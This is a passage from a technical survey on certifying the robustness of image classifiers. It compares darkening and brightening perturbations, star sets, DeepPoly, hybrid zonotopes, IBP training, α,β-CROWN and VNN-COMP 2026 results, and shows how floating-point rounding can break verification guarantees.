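The two darkening definitions are nearly the same. No pixel exceeds 255, so for the same d and δ, Zhang and Xu's region contains the one defined by Tran, Bak and colleagues.

Tran, Bak and colleagues write that they darken the pixels, and Zhang and Xu describe a brightening attack "which darkens parts of the input images". The name "brightening" would make some sense if they treated 255 as black ink, as LeCun and colleagues do in describing the data, because lowering a value would then lighten the page.

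The original image is a corner of the brightening region S(x, δ), but the darkening region excludes it whenever at least one pixel reaches the threshold, because that pixel cannot keep its value. The darkening region also excludes partial darkening. At δ = 0.05, a pixel of 250 may fall to 10 but not to 125, so a certificate does not cover a stroke that fades halfway. An L∞ ball around a digit with such a pixel would need a radius of at least 0.93 to reach any of the darkened images.

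The bound δ also has a different role here, because d determines which pixels change and δ sets only the width of a narrow interval next to black. As δ approaches 0, the brightening region shrinks to the original image, but the darkening region shrinks to an image in which every pixel at or above d is completely black. The darkening region always contains this erased image, so if the network misclassifies it, the property is false for every δ. One ordinary run of the network on the erased image can check this.

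A pixel of 247 has to stay at 247 when d is 250, but has to turn almost black when d is 245. If a digit contains such a pixel, its regions for these two values of d have no image in common, and a network may fail at d = 250 yet pass at d = 245. With the original definition, however, the regions are nested.

### Linear bounds, star sets and hybrid zonotopes

The darkening papers compare three enclosures that are usually tighter than AI2's. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which gives every neuron an interval, plus a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons. DeepPoly bounds a later value by replacing each neuron with the appropriate linear bound until only the inputs remain. In the paper's example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs take x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as inputs. Their outputs are at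 most 0.5·(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5·(x₁ − x₂) + 1, so the sum of the outputs is at most x₁ + 2, and therefore at most 3. Adding the two output intervals would give a looser upper bound of 4.

The triangle around an unstable ReLU has two lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. DeepPoly keeps only one, since keeping both could make the number of constraints explode in later layers. It picks the edge that gives the smaller area, which for z between l and u is u·(u − l)/2 with h ≥ 0 and (−l)·(u − l)/2 with h ≥ z. In the two-pixel classifier used earlier, z = p₂ − p₃ lies in [−0.15, 0.1], so DeepPoly keeps h ≥ 0. With this edge, it computes the exact minimum margin for all three versions of score B, including the one where DeepZ's rule fell 0.01 short.

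Dropping an edge can still make a proof fail. Suppose the margin were h − z + 0.01 for the same ReLU. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so this margin is at least 0.01. But if the only lower bound on h is 0, the guaranteed margin is 0 − 0.1 + 0.01 = −0.09.

A star set keeps both edges. It has the form of a zonotope, but its symbols may have to satisfy any set of linear inequalities. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that a star set can encode any zonotope and need not be symmetric. For each unstable ReLU, Tran, Bak and colleagues add one new symbol β and three constraints, one for each side of the triangle. If z = −1 + α, with α between −2 and 2, then z ranges from −3 to 1 and the constraints are

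β ≥ 0, β ≥ −1 + α, β ≤ 0.5 + 0.25α

With both lower edges in place, a star set proves the margin of 0.01 in the example above.

Max pooling works similarly. The new symbol, β, must be at least as large as every value that could be the maximum, and no larger than the highest value the window can contain. In the earlier example with p₂ and p₃, AI2's join placed the maximum minus p₃ in [−0.1, 0.1]. A star set has β ≥ p₃ and β ≤ 1, which gives the exact range, [0, 0.1].

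Finding the range of a value in a star set requires solving linear programs, which is slow. Tran, Bak and colleagues estimate that doing this for every value in one large layer would take about ten hours, at 0.01 seconds per program. Their tool, NNV, therefore first computes rough ranges and solves linear programs only for the values that these ranges leave uncertain.

Star sets are convex, so they still contain points inside the triangle that no ReLU produces. A hybrid zonotope can avoid this by adding binary symbols, each of which is either −1 or 1 and nothing in between:

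v = c₀ + c₁·e₁ + … + c_m·e_m + g₁·s₁ + … + g_k·s_k, with every e between −1 and 1, and every s equal to −1 or 1

Linear equations may also link the symbols. The graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two line segments, and one binary symbol can select between them. As a result, when the inputs to a ReLU network form a hybrid zonotope, the exact set of outputs is also a hybrid zonotope. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses this property.

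A hybrid zonotope with 20 binary symbols can compactly describe about a million pieces, but finding the range of a value in it means solving a mixed-integer linear program, which may take exponential time. Zhang and Xu reduce the work in two ways. First, they use a binary symbol for a ReLU only if its interval [l, u] extends far enough on both sides of zero that |l|/u and u/|l| both exceed a chosen number γ. Otherwise they use the triangle. For the interval [−0.15, 0.1], the ratios are 1.5 and 0.67, so the ReLU gets a binary symbol at γ = 0.5 but a triangle at γ = 0.7. Second, they remove neurons that can barely affect the next layer and add an interval to that layer to cover the error. Without these two shortcuts, the method is exact.

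### Star sets against DeepPoly

Tran, Bak and colleagues trained a small, a medium and a large convolutional network and chose 100 digits that the networks classify correctly. They tested three thresholds and three values of δ. The clearest difference between the methods in the percentage of digits proved robust was on the medium network.

| d | Pixels darkened, on average | Star sets, δ = 0.005 | Star sets, δ = 0.015 | DeepPoly, δ = 0.005 | DeepPoly, δ = 0.015 |
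|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15 | 99 | 99 | 86 | 65 |
| 245 | 21 | 95 | 95 | 74 | 46 |
| 240 | 25 | 90 | 88 | 69 | 38 |

At d = 240 and δ = 0.015, star sets proved 88% of the digits robust and DeepPoly proved 38%. Both methods are sound, so at least 50 of the 62 digits on which DeepPoly failed are robust. The gap was much narrower on the small network, where star sets proved 71% and DeepPoly 65% at the same setting. On the large network, star sets proved 99% at this setting, while DeepPoly ran out of memory.

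DeepPoly's success rate on the medium network falls steeply as δ grows, while the rate for star sets hardly changes. This makes sense if the outcome depends mainly on whether the network can still classify the erased image correctly. Widening the interval next to black from about one grey level to about four makes few new misclassifications possible, but it loosens DeepPoly's bounds.

A 2025 rerun of the benchmark supports this reading. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues tested a new tool on the same three networks, still under the name "brightening attacks". At d = 240, StarV proves 73% of the digits robust for the small network at all three values of δ, while NNV drops from 73% to 71%. The network may well misclassify the erased images of the other 27%, but neither paper reports running the networks on the erased images. On the medium network at d = 240 and δ = 0.015, both tools prove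 88% robust, but the fastest version of StarV takes 0.64 seconds and NNV takes 5.4.

In the 2020 experiment on the large network, star sets prove 99% of the digits at d = 250, 100% at d = 245 and 99% at d = 240. The proof for one digit therefore fails at d = 250 but succeeds at d = 245, where more of its pixels turn black. This would be impossible if the regions were nested.

### Why zonotopes proved nothing

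Tran, Bak and colleagues also tried zonotopes, but could not prove any of the networks robust with them. In one example, they darkened a 0 with d = 250 and δ = 0.05. They had to plot the score ranges on an axis from −600 to 600 for zonotopes, but only from −8 to 8 for star sets and DeepPoly. Zonotopes also took 93 seconds, compared with 0.74 for star sets and 0.3 for DeepPoly.

This is surprising because AI2 used zonotopes to prove eight of ten brightening properties on a convolutional network at δ = 0.045. The two experiments differ in the region, the networks and the code.

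The size of the region is an unlikely cause. At δ = 0.015, each of the 15 to 25 darkened pixels has an interval less than four grey levels wide, while AI2's pixels could rise by up to 11 levels. Small margins do not explain score ranges in the hundreds, though the margins may be smaller on the darkened images because these look less like the training data. Star sets and DeepPoly also handled the same images.

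Tran, Bak and colleagues blame the many new variables that the zonotope method introduces. That cannot be the whole explanation, since star sets also gain a new variable for every unstable ReLU. The networks could still have some feature that magnifies zonotope errors in particular.

The code is another suspect. The zonotope method in this test was not the original DeepZ but a new implementation in NNV. *NNV* (2020) describes the sets it produces as very conservative compared with star sets. (DeepPoly was also a new implementation, so the 38% may not be what the original tool would achieve.)

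Tran, Bak and colleagues give some evidence about the original code in an appendix. They ran ERAN, the toolbox that contains DeepZ, on a CIFAR-10 network with convolutional and max pooling layers. This time they used the true brightening region of Gehr and colleagues, so their paper uses the same name and symbol, δ, for two different perturbations. The network classified 48 of the 100 test photographs correctly. The table below shows how many of those 48 each method proved robust, and the lowest grey level that can change if each pixel value is its stored level divided by 255.

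| δ | Lowest eligible grey level | ERAN, zonotopes | NNV, star sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 254 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.008 | 253 | 46 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 253 | 46 | 47 |
| 0.012 | 252 | 44 | 46 |
| 0.015 | 252 | 44 | 46 |

The five bounds produce only three distinct regions, and the results change exactly when the region does. ERAN's running times follow the same pattern, at 122 and 123 seconds for the middle two bounds and 130 and 129 for the last two. This is good evidence that the pixels in this experiment were 8-bit values, as the earlier conversion to grey levels assumed for MNIST.

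The original zonotope code therefore works well on at least one convolutional network. But no pixel in this test can brighten by more than three grey levels, and the region for a photograph without nearly white pixels contains only that photograph. The network and dataset also differ. Running ERAN on the darkened digits would show whether NNV's implementation was at fault, but Tran, Bak and colleagues do not report such a test.

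### Hybrid zonotopes against α-CROWN

Zhang and Xu tested two convolutional networks from a public benchmark on 1,000 randomly chosen MNIST images. They compared hybrid zonotopes with α-CROWN, which uses linear bounds like DeepPoly's but adjusts their slopes to tighten the result. α-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues.

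| Network | d | δ | Hybrid zonotopes, % proved | α-CROWN, % proved | Hybrid zonotopes, seconds | α-CROWN, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 245 | 0.01 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Small | 230 | 0.015 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Small | 200 | 0.05 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 1.75 | 0.59 |
| Large | 245 | 0.01 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Large | 230 | 0.015 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 1.42 | 0.41 |
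| Large | 200 | 0.05 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 3.60 | 0.66 |

At the easier settings, the methods tie or differ by a single image. The binary symbols help only at d = 200 and δ = 0.05, where hybrid zonotopes certify 13 more images on the small network and 21 more on the large one. They take about three times as long on the small network and more than five times as long on the large one. α-CROWN might have closed the gap if given the extra time to split cases, but Zhang and Xu ran it only with its default settings. A September 2025 revision of the paper keeps both the definition and the results.

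The ties suggest that most of the remaining digits are not robust, since two different methods reach the same number. But Zhang and Xu do not report a search for counterexamples, the values of γ, or the limit for removing neurons, so it is unclear how close their enclosures were to exact in these runs.

A failure on this test is not always the network's fault. At d = 200, much of a thick stroke may turn black, leaving only its grey outline, so even a person might hesitate over some of the images. This cannot happen in the brightening region, where nearly white pixels only get whiter.

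### Which percentages are comparable

Results are comparable within a single experiment, where the methods are tested on the same network, images and region. The 88% and 38% on the medium network are comparable, as are the 69.2% and 67.9% on Zhang and Xu's small network. StarV's results are comparable with NNV's because Tran, Choi and colleagues ran both tools on the same benchmark.

AI2's 80% at δ = 0.045 is not comparable with the 69.2% at δ = 0.05, even though the bounds look similar. The lower figure does not indicate that hybrid zonotopes are weaker than AI2's zonotopes, or that the later network is less robust to brightening.

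Even the two darkening experiments are not directly comparable. Both include d = 245 and δ = 0.01, where star sets prove robustness for 78% of the digits on one small network and hybrid zonotopes for 86.2% on another. Because the networks differ and α-CROWN also reaches 86.2% on the second, the gap is not evidence that hybrid zonotopes work better. Tran, Bak and colleagues also used only digits that their networks classify correctly, while Zhang and Xu drew digits at random and report certified accuracy, which counts every misclassified digit as a failure.

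The original meaning is also still in use, as in the benchmark of Anderson and colleagues and the 2026 paper on probabilistic abstract interpretation. Readers can no longer identify the perturbation from the name alone, but they can from the formula. If the original image satisfies the formula, the test is the one that AI2 certified. If the formula requires every pixel above the threshold to end up near zero, it is the darkening test.

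## Networks trained to be provable and today's verifiers

Using boxes, AI2 proved no brightening property of its convolutional network at δ = 0.025 or above. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), from the same year, used boxes to certify 97% of the MNIST test digits on the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, a much larger region. Its analysis was almost the same as AI2's, but it trained the network to keep the boxes small.

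### Training on the worst case a box allows

Two networks can compute the same function and still produce boxes of very different sizes. As a made-up example, take a pixel p that has the value 0.9 and may brighten to 1, and two hidden neurons that both copy it, so h₁ = h₂ = p. Suppose the margin is

3h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.8

The margin equals p − 0.8, so it is at least 0.1. A box does not record that h₁ and h₂ are equal, so its lower bound is 3 · 0.9 − 2 · 1 − 0.8 = −0.1, and the proof fails. If the weights are 1 and 0 instead of 3 and −2, the margin is still p − 0.8, but the box gives the exact lower bound of 0.1.

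Ordinary training cannot tell these two networks apart, because it only uses the scores on the original image. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training also uses the worst scores that the box allows. For every training image, it sends a box through the network, storing each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. An affine layer with weights W and bias b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| · r

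where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the example, each hidden neuron has a radius of 0.05, so the margin has a radius of 0.25 with the first weights and 0.05 with the second. For a ReLU, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the interval.

The training program then makes a list ẑ of worst-case scores, with the lowest possible score for the correct digit and the highest possible score for every other digit. The loss is

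L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here z stands for the scores on the original image, y for the correct digit, and κ for a weight between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy ℓ gets smaller as the correct digit's margin grows, and with two labels it equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)). For κ = 1/2, the loss in the example is 0.69 with the first weights and 0.64 with the second, so reducing the loss favours the network with the smaller box.

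Gowal and colleagues found that this works well only if the region starts as a single image and grows gradually to its full radius. They also lower κ from 1 to 1/2 as the region grows. On their smallest network, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for an earlier method that used tighter bounds.

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018), by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev of the group behind AI2, introduced the idea of training a network on the output of an abstract interpreter. It used both boxes and zonotopes. Gowal and colleagues changed the loss, merged the last layer into the comparison of scores and added the gradual schedule. They concluded that the tighter zonotopes were unnecessary.

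### Why the loosest enclosure trains best

After IBP training, boxes certify nearly as many digits as an exact solver. At radius 0.3, Gowal and colleagues certified 91.79% of the test digits with boxes alone and 91.95% with an exact solver that had up to ten minutes per digit. At radius 0.1, boxes certified 97.08% and the solver 97.77%.

Surprisingly, training with tighter enclosures usually works worse than IBP training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, mention two explanations from earlier work. The first is that tighter enclosures make the loss less smooth and therefore harder to minimise. The second comes from *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), which found that IBP training makes a network's boxes tighter, while training with other enclosures does not.

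IBP training can also constrain a network too much, which costs accuracy. Newer methods therefore combine boxes with attacks:

- SABR uses a smaller box, placed around an adversarial image inside the region.
- TAPS uses boxes for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on an attacked image.

These losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid, because a sound verifier checks the finished network regardless of how it was trained.

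### Certified accuracy on MNIST

The best results for 2025 and 2026 in the sources used here come from Melis and colleagues and from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark in which Mao and colleagues retrained earlier methods with systematic tuning. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, first trains a "teacher" network on attacked images. It then trains a second network to give the same answers on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, while an IBP term keeps the second network's boxes small. Melis and colleagues certified the second network, which has seven layers, with α,β-CROWN.

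| Method | Accuracy, network for 0.1 | Certified at 0.1 | Accuracy, network for 0.3 | Certified at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues (2018) | 98.94% | 97.77% | 98.34% | 91.95% |
| IBP, CTBench | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| SABR, CTBench | 99.08% | 98.40% | 98.66% | 93.68% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 99.18% | 98.37% | 98.74% | 93.90% |
| TAPS or its variant STAPS, CTBench | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.56% | 93.95% |
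| AD-CERT (2026) | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.85% | 93.98% |

AD-CERT's lead over TAPS at radius 0.1 is one image out of 10,000 in the test set. Most of the improvement since 2018 came without a new kind of loss. At radius 0.3, plain IBP gained 1.85 percentage points through better training, different networks and newer verifiers, and all the later methods together added only 0.18. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several methods equally thoroughly on several datasets and similarly found that recent advances are much smaller than the original papers suggest, especially at larger radii.

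AutoAttack failed to fool the AD-CERT network on 98.55% of the images at radius 0.1, so a better verifier could certify at most two more images in 10,000. At radius 0.3, it could certify at most 66 more.

Training a network to be provable lowers its ordinary accuracy only slightly on MNIST. The AD-CERT network for radius 0.1 classifies 99.25% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.47% for its teacher. CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs, is much harder. With a radius of 8/255 (about 0.03), accuracy falls from 73.55% for the teacher to 53.69%, and only 35.84% of the images are certified.

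### From the L∞ ball back to brightening

A certificate on the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around a digit also covers all six of AI2's brightening regions for that digit, because the ball contains them. The AD-CERT network has such certificates for 98.53% of the test digits, so these digits are certified against brightening with no separate proof. The network's certified accuracy for brightening cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy of 99.25%, so it lies between 98.53% and 99.25% at each of the six bounds.

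AI2 proved robustness for eight of ten digits at δ = 0.045 on an ordinarily trained network. The new figure is much stronger evidence because it covers the whole test set and requires the correct label. But it applies only to the new network and does not settle any of the properties that AI2 left unproven.

A certificate on the ball also covers brightening for ordinarily trained networks, but these networks rarely have one. Gowal and colleagues' ordinarily trained network misread 0.65% of clean digits, and projected gradient descent within radius 0.1 made it misread 27.72%. No sound verifier can certify these digits on the ball. They may still be robust to brightening, because the images that fool the network can differ from the original in dark pixels, which brightening leaves unchanged. For the remaining digits, the exact solver could not establish a useful bound in the time allowed. Certifying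 such a network against brightening therefore requires a direct proof on the smaller region, as in AI2.

Training on attacked images does not solve this problem. At radius 0.1, AutoAttack failed to fool the teacher on 98.97% of the digits, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero, although ten failures in a row would not be very surprising even if the true rate were 20%.

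### What boxes can certify in principle

IBP training can only succeed if there are networks for which box analysis gives tight bounds. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that such networks exist. For every continuous function f on a bounded region and every tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates f and meets the following bound. If f ranges from l to u on an input box, box analysis of the network returns an interval whose ends are within the tolerance of l and u.

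The proof builds the network from many small steps. For example, if f takes values between 0 and 1, each of ten steps can add 0.1 to the output once f passes that step's threshold. On a box where f ranges from 0.32 to 0.58, the lowest steps are always on, the highest are always off, and a few in between may be either. Adding up their intervals gives roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Interval addition loses little here because all the undecided steps reach their minimum at the same input, the one where f is lowest.

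*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) shows that two hidden layers are enough, but that converting an arbitrary network into a form boxes can analyse is NP-hard. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends the existence result to the rounded arithmetic computers use.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that box analysis has limits even for three points on a line. The points are −2, 0 and 2, and the network's output must be positive in the regions around the outer two and negative in the region around the middle one. The regions may have any radius r below 1, so neighbouring regions can come arbitrarily close to each other. Some networks are robust on all these regions, but for every ReLU network there is some r below 1 for which boxes cannot prove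 that the network meets the requirement.

A simple family of networks shows what happens. For a constant c between 0 and 1, let

f(x) = ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(−x − c) − (1 − c)

The output is negative for x between −1 and 1 and positive outside, as required. On the middle region, from −r to r, a box allows both ReLUs to reach their maximum at once, although they actually reach it at opposite ends. The proof therefore works only if r is less than (1 + c)/2. This limit is 0.5 with c = 0 and 0.95 with c = 0.9. It approaches 1 as c increases but never reaches it.

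This is consistent with the approximation theorem, which allows a small error. The error matters only where two regions almost touch, because the output there has to change sign within a very short distance.

For networks with a single hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit that also applies when the regions are well separated. They place points two units apart, with outputs alternating between 1 and −1. At radius 0.5, boxes cannot prove such a network robust around nine or more of these points.

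Mirman and colleagues think their results explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is plausible but unproven, because for deep networks the theorem only rules out proofs that cover all regions up to the point where the regions touch, and the researchers do not show that photographs of different objects are that close together. The MNIST results show that, at least for digits, much can still be proved in practice despite the limit.

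### How a complete verifier decides

α,β-CROWN, the tool that certified the AD-CERT network, combines the linear bounds of α-CROWN with branching. DeepPoly bounds an unstable ReLU h = ReLU(z) from below by either 0 or z. α-CROWN instead uses the line αz, which is sound for every α between 0 and 1. It adjusts α for each ReLU by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible.

A made-up network with one input t between −1 and 1 shows how this works. Its margin is

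0.6 − h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(t) and h₂ = ReLU(2t − 1)

The true minimum is 0.1, at t = 0.5. For a lower bound on the margin, we need an upper bound on h₁ and a lower bound on h₂. These are 0.5t + 0.5 and α(2t − 1), which gives

0.1 − α + (2α − 0.5)·t

DeepPoly would choose α = 0, which would give a bound of −0.4. The best choice, α = 0.25, removes the term with t and raises the bound to −0.15, which is still too low for a proof.

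The verifier now branches on h₁. If t is negative, both ReLUs return 0 and the margin is 0.6. Otherwise h₁ equals t exactly, and the bound becomes 0.6 − α + (2α − 1)·t. With α = 0.5, this is 0.1, the true minimum. Both branches have positive bounds, so the proof is complete.

In a digit classifier, a branch's condition z ≥ 0 usually involves many pixels, so it does not simply narrow one pixel's range. The verifier uses the condition by subtracting β·z from the margin, where β ≥ 0 is the β in the tool's name. Since z is not negative on this branch, the subtraction never raises the margin, so any lower bound on the result also holds for the margin. Gradient ascent chooses β together with the α values.

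This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier drops every branch with a positive bound and splits the others further, processing many branches in parallel on a graphics processor. Once every ReLU on a branch is decided, the network is affine there and the verifier can compute its minimum exactly. The number of branches can grow exponentially, so the verifier often stops at a time limit. To reduce the number of branches, α,β-CROWN also adds linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values, and it can pass small networks to an exact solver.

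Even on MNIST, α,β-CROWN leaves some provable cases undecided. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested a different kind of bound on 300 digits at radius 0.2. On one IBP-trained network, the new bound certified 83.33% of the digits and α,β-CROWN certified 81.67%, a difference of five digits. Projected gradient descent failed to fool the network on 86%, so up to eight digits beyond those the new bound certified may also be robust.

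### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN also won this year's verification competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner solved 3,164 of them, or 94%.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT came third. Like AI2, it is an abstract interpreter based on zonotopes, but it also uses branching. The table shows the main-track results for these tools and four others.

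| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong or without a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs projected gradient descent and then attempts a proof with optimised linear bounds, without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Hardware may explain part of the gap, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, the result suggests that branching matters much more for proofs than for finding ordinary counterexamples.

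One set of 60 problems contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, as in SoundnessBench. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The winner's only wrong answer was in this set.

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a verification problem is. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters, though some of these allow only one pixel to change. It solved 38 of 60 problems on much smaller image classifiers trained to be provable. Kaulen had selected the 60 to include many hard ones. In his preliminary tests on 60,000 problems for the same networks, about 5% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

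A tool named Agate gave 955 wrong answers, more than all the other tools combined. Its developer traced its poor result partly to a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and a bug of that kind does not produce false proofs.

A low count of wrong answers does not show that a tool is sound. The organisers can normally reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, and its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two wrong answers.

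ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems about two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The designers of this set had removed every problem for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. The lack of a counterexample does not establish that ACT's answers are all correct, though they may be. It would help to require tools to supply proofs with their positive answers, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

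## When the proof and the running program differ

A correct certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function that has fixed weights, calculates with exact real numbers, and takes its inputs from a stated region. A program that reads digits rounds its results as it goes, and other code prepares the images it receives. The certificate carries over to the program only under these conditions:

- The program uses the same weights as the certified function.
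- It prepares images in the same way, so that the numbers reaching the first layer lie in the certified region.
- The verifier has no bug that affects the result.
- The proof allows for rounding, both in the verifier's own calculations and in the network's.

### Weights and preprocessing

If a developer quantizes a network's weights to eight bits so that it fits on a phone, the resulting network computes a different function, and the original certificate does not apply to it.

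Differences in preprocessing are easier to overlook. Suppose the certificate assumes that grey levels are divided by 255, but the program divides them by 256. A pixel of level 128 then becomes 0.5 instead of 0.502. The brightening region S(x, δ) keeps this pixel fixed at 0.502, so the program's image lies outside the region even without any brightening. A certificate on an L∞ ball of radius 0.1 would still cover the program's unbrightened image, because the two scalings never differ by more than 0.004.

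If a program centres new images by their centre of mass, as LeCun and colleagues did for MNIST, a certificate for S(x, δ) covers only brightening that happens after centring. Brightening one side of a stroke before centring might move the centre of mass from 13.49 to 13.51, and rounding could then shift the whole digit by one pixel.

### Bugs in the verifier

Stuart and Duggirala, in *Comparison of Two Approaches for Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, found a likely bug by reading the code of a search-based tool by Dutta and colleagues. The tool looks for the largest value an output can take, then uses the commercial solver Gurobi to try to prove that no input gives a larger one. Sometimes Gurobi stops without finding either a proof or an input that gives a larger value, and the tool appears to treat this as a proof.

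Stuart and Duggirala compared the search-based tool with abstract interpretation on a small MNIST network, using four images and four noise limits ε from 0.02 to 0.05. Every pixel could rise by up to ε, so each region contains the brightening region S(x, ε). The search-based tool reported 9 of the 16 properties as proved and took about 8,000 seconds for each. Abstract interpretation proved 11 in under a second each. Gurobi's result was inconclusive for two of the nine, so the search-based tool had not proved them. Abstract interpretation proved both, so the reported results were correct.

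A second tool cannot always settle the matter, because it may fail to prove a true property. Benchmarks with planted counterexamples avoid this problem because their designers know the right answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that verifiers often run an attack before attempting a proof, so only a counterexample that the attack misses tests the proof code. All the SoundnessBench problems in the 2025 verification competition had counterexamples, and Kaulen and colleagues note that a claimed proof on any of them probably indicates a bug. The 2026 version, which Ladner and colleagues describe, adds a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. Passing such a test is good evidence that a verifier's proofs are correct, but a bug may only show up on other kinds of network.

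Independent proof checking gives a stronger guarantee. For linear bounds like DeepPoly's, a verifier could output the bounds it chose for each neuron, and a separate program could confirm them and redo the arithmetic. Checking bounds takes much less code than finding good ones. Another option is to prove the verifier itself correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray that is simple enough for such a proof and calculates with exact fractions. Even this certifier can issue false certificates, because its theorem holds only if the network also calculates exactly.

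### How rounding can flip a label

Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits and the 64-bit format about sixteen. Each operation rounds its result to a number the format can store, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total.

The effect is easy to see with three significant digits. Suppose the expected label's score is the sum of 1.00 and six contributions of 0.004, and the other label's score is 1.01.

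| Calculation | Expected label's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.024 | 0.014 |
| Rounded, small numbers first | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| Rounded, starting from 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

In the last row, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, so all six contributions disappear and the label changes. In 32-bit arithmetic, the errors are tens of thousands of times smaller and can change the label only if the margin is tiny compared with the numbers in the sum.

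### Rounding the bounds outwards

A verifier can keep rounding from making its bounds too tight by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example, outward rounding starting from 1.00 gives the interval [1.00, 1.06]. This interval contains the exact score and both rounded scores, and the proof correctly fails.

If the verifier adds the small numbers first, it gets [1.02, 1.03] and proves a margin of at least 0.01. That margin holds for the exact function and for a program that adds in the same order, but a program that starts from 1.00 still returns the wrong label. Outward rounding in one order of addition therefore does not always bound the results of other orders.

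Singh and colleagues claim that both DeepZ and DeepPoly are sound for floating-point arithmetic. DeepZ replaces every coefficient of an affine form with an interval, rounds the interval's ends outwards, and adds error terms because the result of a floating-point sum depends on its order. The researchers state that DeepPoly's rules are sound in real arithmetic but unsound in floating point without such precautions, and then give a version with interval coefficients. For sigmoid and tanh on a narrow range, rounding can make a sloping bound cross the curve it should enclose, so DeepPoly uses a box instead.

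Gehr and colleagues prove AI2's soundness for functions on real numbers, but their description of the implementation does not mention rounding. AI2 takes its boxes and zonotopes from Apron, a general-purpose library, so the soundness of its calculations depends partly on how Apron rounds. AI2's brightening proofs are therefore best read as proofs about the network computed in exact real arithmetic.

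Many newer tools have the same limitation. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic in both the network and their own calculations. The AD-CERT network's certificates come from α,β-CROWN, so they depend on this assumption.

### Verified images that a program misreads

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can produce real counterexamples to a complete verifier's results. They trained small convolutional networks on attacked images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, which uses Gurobi to find the smallest margin in an L∞ ball (radius 0.1 for MNIST).

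They started with 32 verified images from each dataset and darkened each one, multiplying all its pixel values by a factor below 1, until MIPVerify only just reported it as robust. They then used the verifier to find an image in the ball with almost the smallest margin, and added random noise of up to 0.0000002 per pixel to see whether the running program would change the image's label.

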